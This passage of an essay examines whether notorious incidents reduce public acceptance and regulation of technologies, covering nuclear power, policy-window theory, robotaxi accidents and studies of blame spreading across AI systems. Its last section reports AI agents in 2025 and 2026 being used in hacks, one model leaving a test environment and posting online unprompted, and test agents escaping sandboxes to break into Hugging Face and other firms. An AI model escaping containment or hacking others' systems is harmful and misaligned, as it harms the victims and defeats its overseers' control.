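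Some closed plants are also coming back. The Palisades plant in Michigan shut down in 2022 but regained permission to operate in August 2025. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at another of its plants, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity from Three Mile Island's Unit 1, the reactor beside the one that was damaged. Unit 1 resumed operation in 1985 and ran until 2019. Pell, Hearty and Allard (2022), in *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?*, treat energy markets, state regulations and local activism as influences on how long such plants survive. The plan to use Three Mile Island again suggests that stigma does not make a place permanently unusable for nuclear power, because the effect should have been clearest there.

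New construction has not recovered in the same way. AI Impacts points out that technologies usually become cheaper as companies build more of them, so a country that stops building reactors also stops learning how to build them cheaply. When American utilities tried again, the estimated cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and two companies in South Carolina abandoned a similar pair in 2017. An accident that contributes to a long pause in construction can therefore reduce adoption even after people stop worrying about the accident.

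Local opposition has lasted longest. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) finds that a record 46% of Americans want more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53% would oppose a plant in their area. Opposition is well below the 73% Gallup recorded two months after Chernobyl but still above the 45% of 1976. This might suggest that some stigma has survived for half a century, although Harris had already found 56% opposed five months before Three Mile Island. Much of the opposition may be ordinary reluctance to live next to a large industrial site. In 2026, seven in ten Americans told Gallup they would oppose an AI data centre in their area, even though data centres have no history of comparable accidents.

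## Which incidents change the law and which are forgotten

Whether a harmful event leads to rules, and which ones, depends heavily on what a country had in place beforehand. The fourth premise of the popular argument, that such an event leads to rules, omits this condition. Germany's quick exit from nuclear power after Fukushima revived an existing plan. Britain had no such plan and kept its reactors, although people there had seen the same accident on television.

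### Events, windows and attention

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the term in a 1984 book about how issues reach the US government. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, notes that Kingdon also applied it to symbols that catch on and to policymakers' personal experiences. Birkland limits the term to rare events that happen at a particular time and place, do harm or suggest future harm, affect a specific community, and become known to officials and the public at the same time.

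Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract. In earlier work, Birkland looked for effects in the two years after an event. Researchers can therefore use the definition to compare past events, but not to predict which of this year's accidents will matter.

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes how Kingdon treated these as three separate streams, which people he called policy entrepreneurs spend time and money trying to join. An election can open a window without any accident. A focusing event, such as an accident, supplies only the problem, so it may not open a window if nobody has a proposal or the government opposes it. Few of the many publicised school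 shootings in the United States, for example, have led to new federal gun laws.

The theory is easy to apply too generously, because a researcher who knows that a law passed can usually find a problem, a proposal and some political will just before it. DeLeo and colleagues quote a review of more than 300 articles, which found that scholars used the same terms without agreeing on their definitions.

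Windows close partly because people lose interest. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, describes a cycle with five stages:

1. A problem exists, and experts may be worried, but the public pays little attention.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that someone can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise that a solution would cost a lot and require sacrifices.
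4. They become discouraged or bored, and another problem attracts their attention.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the organisations and programmes that governments created during the alarm usually survive.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to follow this path if it hurt a minority, its causes benefited many other people, and it was not exciting in itself. Harm from a popular technology often fits this description, because the product injures a few people while millions find it useful.

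*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of this theory by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. In welfare policy, there were 28 such changes from 1933 to 1959 (about 1.0 a year), 35 in the 1960s, the peak decade (3.5 a year), and 25 from 1970 to mid-1982 (about 2.0 a year). Across the policy areas where this comparison was possible, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

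These figures suggest that attention has lasting effects, but they don't show that alarm caused the changes, and a reorganised agency may do the same work as before. The organisations also don't always last in their original form. Downs's example of one that lasted was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran American anti-poverty programmes. Congress replaced it a few years later and abolished its successor in 1981, but some of its programmes, such as Head Start for young children, still exist.

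Rules may also last because nobody gains much by removing them. AI Impacts observes that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something useful. This would help explain why Europe's 2001 law on GM organisms stayed in force long after British fear of GM food had subsided.

### From an event to a rule

Legislators who want to respond to an event have to decide what caused it. Birkland once assumed that a disaster makes the cause clearer, but later concluded that it can make the cause less clear. After the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School in Colorado, people blamed guns, video games, popular music, lax parents and a shortage of money for school programmes.

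A rough idea of who caused an incident may be enough to change the law. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded police and intelligence powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. People already knew that terrorists were responsible, and most politicians did not wait to learn how the plot had succeeded. The official commission on the attacks did not report until 2004.

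Congress could pass the Patriot Act quickly because conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* explains that attention often shifts before anyone can develop a workable solution. Successful policy entrepreneurs therefore prepare one in advance and, in Kingdon's words, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Britain also tightened its drone rules quickly after the Gatwick scare, using plans that officials had already made.

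A proposal written before an event may fit it badly. The hijackers of 2001 got simple weapons through airport security and then broke into the cockpits. According to Birkland, the attacks also revived older proposals for better bomb detection and closer control of airport employees, neither of which would have stopped the hijackings. These may have been good ideas, but anyone predicting the new rules from the details of the attacks would have missed them.

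Someone also has to press for the proposal against opposition. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, finds that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a focusing event. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified to Congress more often than before and referred to the spill specifically. Oil companies testified less often and preferred to talk about oil spills in general. After Three Mile Island, which left no visible damage, the nuclear industry was much more willing than the oil companies to discuss its accident, and its representatives argued that the backup systems had worked.

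Delay helps opponents of a rule, because the public may begin to think about the rule's cost. Supporters therefore have reason to hurry, and may accept a weak rule while the public is still interested.

Finally, some public body must have the power to act. After Columbine, Congress couldn't easily restrict violent entertainment, which the Constitution protects, and it doesn't run schools, so it concentrated on harsher penalties and money for school security. The resulting laws reflected Congress's powers more than most people's views of what had caused the massacre.

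Even a body with the power to act may be unwilling to use it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and who has a say in it. A government agency that promoted nuclear power and a friendly congressional committee held such a monopoly over American nuclear policy. Birkland cites research showing that this monopoly had collapsed by 1974, and Congress then created a separate regulator. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, policymakers were therefore already much more willing to restrict nuclear power.

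### Five conditions for international agreement

Agreements between countries are harder to reach because no legislature can impose them. People who work on AI policy use the term "warning shot" for an event that makes larger future dangers credible without itself being a global catastrophe, and they often hope that one would persuade governments to cooperate. One comparison of historical warning shots examines Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and several epidemics. It finds that agreement is more likely under five conditions:

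- An international body already has the expertise and standing to bring countries together.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' political interests point the same way.
- A technical or legal solution is available.

Chernobyl is a strong example of an incident that changed the law. The fallout crossed much of Europe, and governments could trace it to a Soviet reactor. Both the Soviet Union and Western countries already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency. On 21 May 1986, less than four weeks after the explosion, the agency's board decided to have government experts draft two conventions, one requiring countries to warn others of a nuclear accident and one making it easier to send help.

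Watanabe reports in *Multilateral conventions* that experts from 62 countries drafted two conventions within five weeks, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. The IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September 1986, exactly five months after the Chernobyl accident. The early warning convention came into force on 27 October and the assistance convention the following February. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136 parties to the early warning convention.

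The experts built on guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting accidents, which the IAEA had published in 1984 and 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reports that the Soviet Union took nearly three days to disclose the Chernobyl accident, even though it had helped draft the guidelines that became the basis of the early-warning treaty. Asked whether the treaty would have made a difference, the agency's head, Hans Blix, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

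Governments could agree quickly partly because the treaties required little of them. A country has to report an accident only if radioactive material is likely to cross its border and affect safety in another country. The Netherlands wanted governments to report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, and others wanted the treaty to cover nuclear weapons. The conference referred these proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. The Soviet Union refused to consider compensating Western countries for contaminated food.

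The conventions, which quickly followed the worst reactor accident in history, did not restrict nuclear power either. Their drafters hoped they would keep reactors running. Delegates stressed that the agreements would help restore public confidence in nuclear power, and Blix saw "no mood of dismantling nuclear power" among the agency's members. This counts against moving directly from the fourth premise to the fifth, that rules and attitudes together reduce adoption.

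The ozone layer is a less clear-cut example. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed a general convention to cooperate on the problem. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. They strengthened the protocol repeatedly, and countries have now phased out about 98% of the ozone-depleting chemicals they used in 1990.

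According to the comparison, the ozone hole made the danger urgent when almost everything else was ready, but two of the five conditions were only partly in place when governments reached this agreement, the most successful of the group. The cause of the hole was not yet clear, because scientists announced the aircraft measurements that tied it firmly to chlorine about two weeks after the signing. The solution was also only partly available. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986 but said that substitutes would take about five years to develop.

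This doesn't refute the comparison, which offers the conditions only as a rough map of what helps. But its method can't support a much stronger claim. Five conditions, each present or absent, give 32 combinations, and the comparison has only a handful of cases. Its author picked cases partly because people discussing AI governance often mention them. Someone who already knows that an agreement succeeded may also judge the conditions more favourably.

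Fukushima shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. It received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA still existed, but governments adopted only a non-binding action plan. This may be because much less harm crossed borders, or because the conventions adopted after Chernobyl already covered warnings and assistance, leaving less to agree on. Governments can also make treaties without a disaster, as they did for Antarctica in 1959 and outer space in 1967.

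### Notorious uses that left a technology largely free

These cases are all famous, so they are a poor guide to how often a notorious event leads to lasting restrictions. People looking for examples of backlash tend to remember the technologies that provoked it.

Bitcoin, a digital currency that people can send without a bank, became notorious in 2011 because people used it to buy illegal drugs on a website called Silk Road. That year, two American senators demanded that the authorities shut the site down. The FBI did so in October 2013 and arrested its founder, Ross Ulbricht. But at a Senate hearing the following month, officials said that digital currencies also had legitimate uses, and the price of bitcoin rose sharply.

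American rules focused on businesses that exchange bitcoin for ordinary money, requiring them to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. In January 2024 regulators allowed stock exchanges to list funds that hold bitcoin. Other governments were less tolerant, and China banned trading in 2021, citing financial risk as well as fraud and money laundering.

Bitcoin may have escaped a ban in the United States because every payment appears in a public record, which helps the police trace criminals without stopping other people from using it. It also soon had owners and companies that could lose money from a ban and lobby against one. GM food had few such defenders among British shoppers.

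3D printing, in which a machine builds an object layer by layer from a digital design, gained notoriety in May 2013 when Defense Distributed, a Texas group, fired a mostly plastic printed pistol called the Liberator and published the plans online. People downloaded the plans about 100,000 times within days, before the State Department ordered the group to remove them under arms export rules. That December Congress renewed an old ban on guns that metal detectors can't find, but it did not add restrictions on printers, and dentists, engineers and hobbyists kept using them.

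A 2023 bill in New York would have required background checks for people buying 3D printers that could make guns, which would have affected many harmless users, but it did not become law. The lack of injuries at the Liberator's launch does not seem enough to explain the mild response, since GM food met a backlash without a proven injury.

A numerical example shows how much selective memory could distort the picture. Suppose that 100 technologies each have a notorious harmful use early on, and that 20 of them suffer a lasting backlash. People remember all 20 of these cases, but only 16 of the other 80. Someone who collects the remembered cases will find a backlash in

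20 / (20 + 16) = 20/36 ≈ 56%

of them, although the true rate is 20%. If people remember only 8 of the 80 technologies that recovered, the apparent rate rises to 20/28, or about 71%. The collector could describe every case accurately and still be badly wrong about how common backlash is.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. AI Impacts can't supply them because it deliberately chose valuable technologies that people had held back. That is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint happens. One of its cases shows that restraint can happen without a disaster. Climate scientists and activists largely prevented research into cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, although nobody had yet used the technique on a large scale.

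Edward Lawless's *Technology and Social Shock* (1977) describes 45 cases of public alarm over technology. Researchers could use them to compare alarms that led to lasting restrictions with alarms that faded. But the sample leaves out harmful uses that alarmed nobody, so it would probably overstate the risk of backlash.

A better study would choose the technologies before looking at what happened to them. Researchers could list every major consumer technology introduced in a given decade, identify the most notorious harm from each in its first five years, and record public opinion, regulation and use of the technology twenty years later. Writers on technological disasters seldom do this, perhaps because they would have to include many uninteresting cases.

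### The five main cases compared

The table lists what followed the events for five of the main technologies, using the three measures of acceptance. In several cases, what followed had other causes.

| Technology | What people said | Rules | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food | In Britain, perceived risk rose and fell again, but perceived benefit stayed low | Britain tightened its rules, and the EU stopped approving new products until 2004 | British shops and manufacturers withdrew GM ingredients, while GM crops spread elsewhere |
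| Drones | American support for specific civilian uses barely changed, but worry about privacy rose | Many American states restricted police drones, and few restricted private ones | Recreational, commercial and police use grew |
| Facial recognition | Answers varied widely by user and purpose, with no good comparison over time | Some American cities banned police use and later loosened the bans, and the EU limited live scanning by police | Use grew in phones, airports and policing |
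| Gene editing | American support for preventing disease probably did not collapse, while worry rose in Japan | China made implanting edited embryos a crime, but treatment of patients remained legal | Doctors began using approved treatments |
| Nuclear power | American support fell after accidents and later recovered, but local opposition lasted | The United States tightened safety rules, and Germany closed its reactors | American orders collapsed before Three Mile Island, output then tripled, and democracies built fewer reactors after Chernobyl |

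## Whether one AI system's failure counts against all of them

Self-driving cars are not in the table because they allow a narrower test of the second premise. The question for drones was whether people who dislike missile strikes also object to crop-spraying drones. An AI company may also suffer when a competitor's product fails, even if both products do the same harmless job. Experiments suggest that people quite readily extend their judgement of one AI system to others. Yet when the robotaxi company Cruise lost its permits after an accident in 2023, its main competitor kept operating and grew.

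### An assistant that sabotages its colleagues

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) asked Americans to read a short story about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant installs malicious software on the company's equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts everyone's work before a deadline, and many colleagues are scolded for poor performance. In the other version, the assistant installs ordinary software by the standard procedure and nothing goes wrong.

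Participants then rated the assistant and its group. On the main scale, they rated from 1 to 7 how likely each was to behave immorally, for example by doing something illegal after an authority figure had forbidden it. On other scales, they rated how likely each was to behave well and how much moral concern it deserved.

The first experiment had 720 participants, who rated either chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. In the second, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked 684 participants about all AIs and all humans. They had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The table gives the average ratings for immoral behaviour.

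| Group that people rated | After the harmless story | After the sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first experiment, blame spread to both chatbots and humans as groups, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. In the second, it spread from one AI to all AIs but not from one human to all humans. The rating of Ezal, the AI at fault, rose by 2.79 points, and about two-fifths of that change carried over to AIs in general.

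The effects were moderate. In the first experiment, the assistant's conduct explained about 13% of the variation in the group ratings that the other factors left unexplained. In the second, it explained 6%, and the gap between AIs and humans explained 4%. For moral concern, that gap explained about 1%.

Manoli and colleagues call the result of the second experiment a double standard, because one member's act worsened people's opinion of AIs as a group more than their opinion of humans. But even after reading about the sabotage, participants expected less immoral behaviour from AIs (3.61) than other participants expected from humans after the harmless story (4.05). Someone who has met thousands of people and few AIs has good reason to learn more from one bad AI than from one bad person, just as one air taxi crash is more informative than one coach crash.

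The two experiments also differed in three ways: the assistant had a name, the groups were much broader, and everyone rated both AIs and humans. Any of these could explain why blame stopped spreading among humans. "All humans" is a far more familiar and varied group than "human assistants", so the result may depend on which group the researchers asked about.

### Failures of government algorithms

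Most AI failures are errors, not sabotage. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on how people react to such errors, with 3,724 participants. In the first, people read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, as it actually had, and half read that a person had. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

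Longoni and colleagues call this extra generalisation algorithmic transference. In the main experiments, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.65 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, there would be a 59% to 68% chance that a randomly chosen person who had read about an algorithm would give a higher rating than one who had read about a human, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Technology workers showed the effect too, and scores on a test of AI knowledge did not predict who would generalise more. The effect was stronger among people who felt uncomfortable with new technology.

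They attribute this to people thinking that algorithms are all much alike. In one experiment, participants rated how similar algorithms doing such work are to each other at 5.60 out of 7, and people doing it at 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for most of the extra generalisation. Three other experiments each added a condition that might weaken the effect. The table shows how likely people thought another error was in each case.

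| Added condition | Another algorithm | Another person | Result in the added condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The states' algorithms have very little in common | 5.28 | 4.39 | 4.64 |
| A person uses the second algorithm's result but makes the final decision | 5.39 | 4.60 | 4.30 |
| A brand makes the error, and people rate another brand | 5.14 | 4.46 | 4.21 |

The first two conditions removed the difference between algorithms and people. But the similarity study is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers told participants that the algorithms would be hard to group together, which nearly gave them the answer. The human oversight result may only mean that people expect a supervisor to catch mistakes, and they could still have thought the second algorithm was as bad as the first.

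People generalised less from one brand to another than from one algorithm to another, and they mostly attributed the brand's error to human decisions. The public may therefore generalise less from a failure it blames on a company's managers than from one it blames on the company's software.

A weakness of these experiments is that they compared a failed algorithm with a failed person, and the ones described here lacked a group that hadn't read about a failure. The results may therefore reflect an existing expectation that algorithms make more errors. To reduce this problem, several experiments told all participants that between 35% and 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate. The experiment on similarity also makes general distrust of algorithms a less likely explanation, since that distrust should have remained when participants learned that the algorithms differed.

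### Newer studies

Later studies have mostly found the same pattern but disagree about the reason. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in different settings. In all four, people generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human one. The paper attributes this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes, which differs from the belief that all AIs are alike. If this is right, a company could limit the damage by showing that it had corrected the fault.

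Schulman, Bigman and Ferguson offer another explanation in the conference programme for EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026). In six studies, people expected an AI's performance to vary less than a human's, so they changed their opinion of the AI faster after the same change in performance. This difference in speed disappeared when the researchers gave people the same information about how much each one's performance varied. Improvements also changed opinions of AI faster, so a reputation that falls quickly after an error could also recover quickly. But these studies were about opinions of a single AI and don't show that praise spreads to its competitors.

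Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured choices as well as opinions in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and decided each time whether to accept its answer. If a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate for the next task tended to start 3 to 4 points higher. These estimates strongly influenced whether people relied on the AI. But within each task, participants changed their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified, so they were not overreacting to single errors.

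That experiment involved one AI doing several jobs. According to Biswas and colleagues, *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

However, people don't treat all AI as identical. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 kinds of AI on qualities such as capacity to think and moral responsibility. The ratings differed enough that the paper warns against treating AI as a single category. Someone could see a robot vacuum cleaner and a chatbot as very different and still lose some trust in both after a scandal, but people have less reason to generalise when they notice more differences.

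Most of this research has the same limits. Participants read about a failure that the researchers had invented or adapted, then answered questions within minutes. Nobody checked whether they felt the same a month later, after hearing from the company, its rivals and their friends. Most studies also recorded what people said rather than what they did. In one of the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, people who read about a failed algorithm said they would be less likely to apply for disability benefits, but someone who needs the money may apply anyway. Participants also usually knew only that the second system was another algorithm, whereas people who see a self-driving car on the street can see which company's name is on it.

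### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The employee who was supposed to take over in an emergency had been watching a television programme on a phone.

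Federal investigators named the employee's inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak oversight. People who followed the case could therefore blame the software, an employee, a company or a state government. Only a fault in the software would give them much reason to doubt self-driving cars in general.

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has regularly asked American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

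| Survey | Share afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

In AAA's surveys, fear of self-driving cars rose by ten points between late 2017 and April 2018. With about 1,000 people in each survey, the margin of error for the change is about four points, so the rise was probably real. The death in Tempe is the obvious explanation, but a driver using Tesla's Autopilot also died in a crash in California five days later. AAA asked about self-driving cars in general, not about Uber's in particular, so the result suggests that blame spread to the whole technology.

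The effect looks much less important in the longer series. Fear after the accident was still lower than in early 2017, before any self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The largest rise in the table, 13 points between 2022 and 2023, did not follow a comparable accident, and fear fell slightly after the Cruise accident of October 2023. The low figures for 2021 and 2022 are harder to interpret, because in 2021 about a third of drivers were unsure and only 14% said they would trust the car.

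Attitudes to AI can worsen without an accident. Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed the Swiss public in early 2022 and again in mid-2023, after the release of ChatGPT (*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, 2025). The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in various kinds of decision rose from 23% to 30%. AAA also ran its 2023 survey only a couple of months after ChatGPT's release. Nobody has shown that the release made drivers more afraid of self-driving cars, but the Swiss result is a reason not to attribute every rise in that fear to the latest crash.

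Herzberg's death in 2018 had some effect on other companies. Toyota and Nvidia paused their road tests. In Chandler, next to Tempe, people threw rocks at Waymo's self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. One man pointed a gun at a Waymo van and told police he hated driverless cars, citing the death in Tempe.

But the governor of Arizona suspended only Uber's tests. Waymo, which said its own cars could have handled the situation, began charging passengers for rides in December 2018 in an area that included Tempe, where the accident happened. Ten weeks after the accident, the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, a self-driving car company owned mostly by General Motors. Uber resumed limited testing in December 2018 but sold its self-driving business two years later.

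### Cruise closes and Waymo grows

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. It said the cars were not safe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. According to the department, Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, and its chief executive resigned in November. A year later, the company admitted to giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

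Cruise survived the loss of its permits and resumed testing with human drivers in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston during 2024. In December 2024 GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. The accident helped cause that decision by setting Cruise back a year while Waymo expanded, but a more patient owner might have continued.

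Waymo kept its permits throughout. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to one of its cars, and state regulators delayed its request to expand. They approved the request a few weeks later, and in June Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone.

Waymo's driverless service has since grown quickly. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. By that month the service had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where it had already carried hundreds of thousands of riders (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a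 week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

These figures show that many people will pay for a ride, but most drivers could still be afraid to take one. A service can grow for years by serving the minority who like it. Ride counts also leave out pedestrians and cyclists, who share the road with the cars whether or not they accept them. Hubbard notes that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, so the number of cars on the street overstates demand.

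Cruise is also only one case, and it was not the market leader. In late 2023 Waymo was the only other large robotaxi service in the United States. If a Waymo car had dragged the pedestrian and Waymo had hidden the video, the country might have lost most of its robotaxi industry.

### What keeps blame with one firm

The experiments and the history of robotaxis conflict less than they first appear to. People generalise from one AI to another when they know nothing else about the second, but in the United States they could learn several things that distinguished Waymo from Uber and Cruise.

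One was that the companies had developed their systems separately. A numerical example shows why this should matter. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that any given company's cars have a dangerous braking fault, and then an accident proves that company A's cars have it. If you believe there is an 80% chance that company B uses the same software, your estimate for B should rise to

(0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 82%

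If you think there is only a 10% chance that they share it, the estimate should be

(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 19%

Blaming the whole industry is therefore reasonable if its products are nearly the same underneath. Different names should not change the estimate, and in the second experiment by Manoli and colleagues, naming the assistant did not stop blame from spreading to other AIs. This problem is more serious for AI software than for cars because many companies sell products that run on the same few language models, so a customer who assumes that two such products share a fault may be right.

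Public safety records help people tell companies apart. Since 2021 federal regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and the regulators publish these reports by company. Waymo also publishes comparisons between its cars and human drivers. Few passengers read this material, but journalists and officials do, and they can use it to check a company's claim that its cars are different. When a new accident happens, a company with millions of driverless miles can point to that record, while a new competitor has to ask people to trust it.

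The regulator's powers probably had the most influence on what happened after the Cruise accident. California issues a separate permit to each company, so officials could suspend Cruise's without writing a new law or stopping Waymo. The suspension may also have reassured people that someone was checking the cars. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, American nuclear regulators also required changes at plants whose owners had done nothing wrong, since those plants might have had similar weaknesses.

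Cruise's dishonesty made this narrow response easier to defend, because hiding a video is a choice by managers and not evidence about another company's software. This fits the experiment in which the effects of errors spread less between brands than between algorithms. But the car pulled over with a person underneath it because of a software failure, and other companies' cars could have had the same fault. Punishing one firm for its conduct can leave a shared fault in place unless the regulator also checks its competitors. A narrow response also depends on officials learning what happened, and in this case the company with the most to lose held the video.

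## The AI agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 and the public reaction

After the Cruise accident, people could see that Waymo was a different company with a different record. They had less reason to distinguish between AI companies in 2026, because by the autumn OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all admitted that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers. Americans are now worried about AI and want companies to develop it more slowly, but much of that worry began before these incidents.

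### Spies and thieves with AI agents

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to do 80% to 90% of the work in several successful operations. According to Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from an AI policy newsletter, the story made front pages, but the urgency had gone within a month. The biggest response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

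Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT in a more damaging attack on nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities. AI did about three-quarters of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. In May the security company Dragos reported that Claude had also done most of the technical work in a breach of a large Mexican water utility. Claude identified the equipment that runs the water supply as a valuable target, although the attackers had not set out to reach it. Claude then planned a way in, but the plan failed.

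Both campaigns were deliberate misuse, so AI companies could blame the culprits. Evidence that models might cause trouble without deliberate misuse drew even less notice. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed, deep inside a 244-page technical document, that a model called Claude Mythos Preview had left a test environment and posted on public web pages, although nobody had told it to. On 1 July the security firm Sysdig described what it thought was the first ransomware attacker to rely on AI from start to finish. According to Digital Spirits, even most AI policy specialists missed the report.

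### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI admitted that the attack had come from its own models.

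OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to limit their access to the internet. Fatimah (2026) explains in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to pursue their goal in the test. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable, unreleased model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, so the break-in was an accident, although the agents had chosen their own target.

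Other disclosures followed within days. On 29 July Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agent had infiltrated Modal Labs, another technology company, as well as Hugging Face. The next day Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. According to PBS, Anthropic found these cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's admission. If each case came from a single run, that is about one in 47,000. Even at that low rate, a company that made a thousand such runs a day would have an incident roughly every seven weeks.

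Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to mistakes in setting up the tests, whereas OpenAI's agent escaped on its own. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. According to a report quoted by Willison (2026), the outside testing company Irregular ran Google's test and was also involved in incidents at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI.

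Experiments suggest that people would blame other AI companies after one company's failure even if they knew nothing else about those companies. In these incidents they had a better reason to do so, because four rivals had made much the same error and shared a contractor. This is a reason to doubt how the industry tests its models, but it doesn't show that a customer's chatbot is unsafe.

### Australia and the September count

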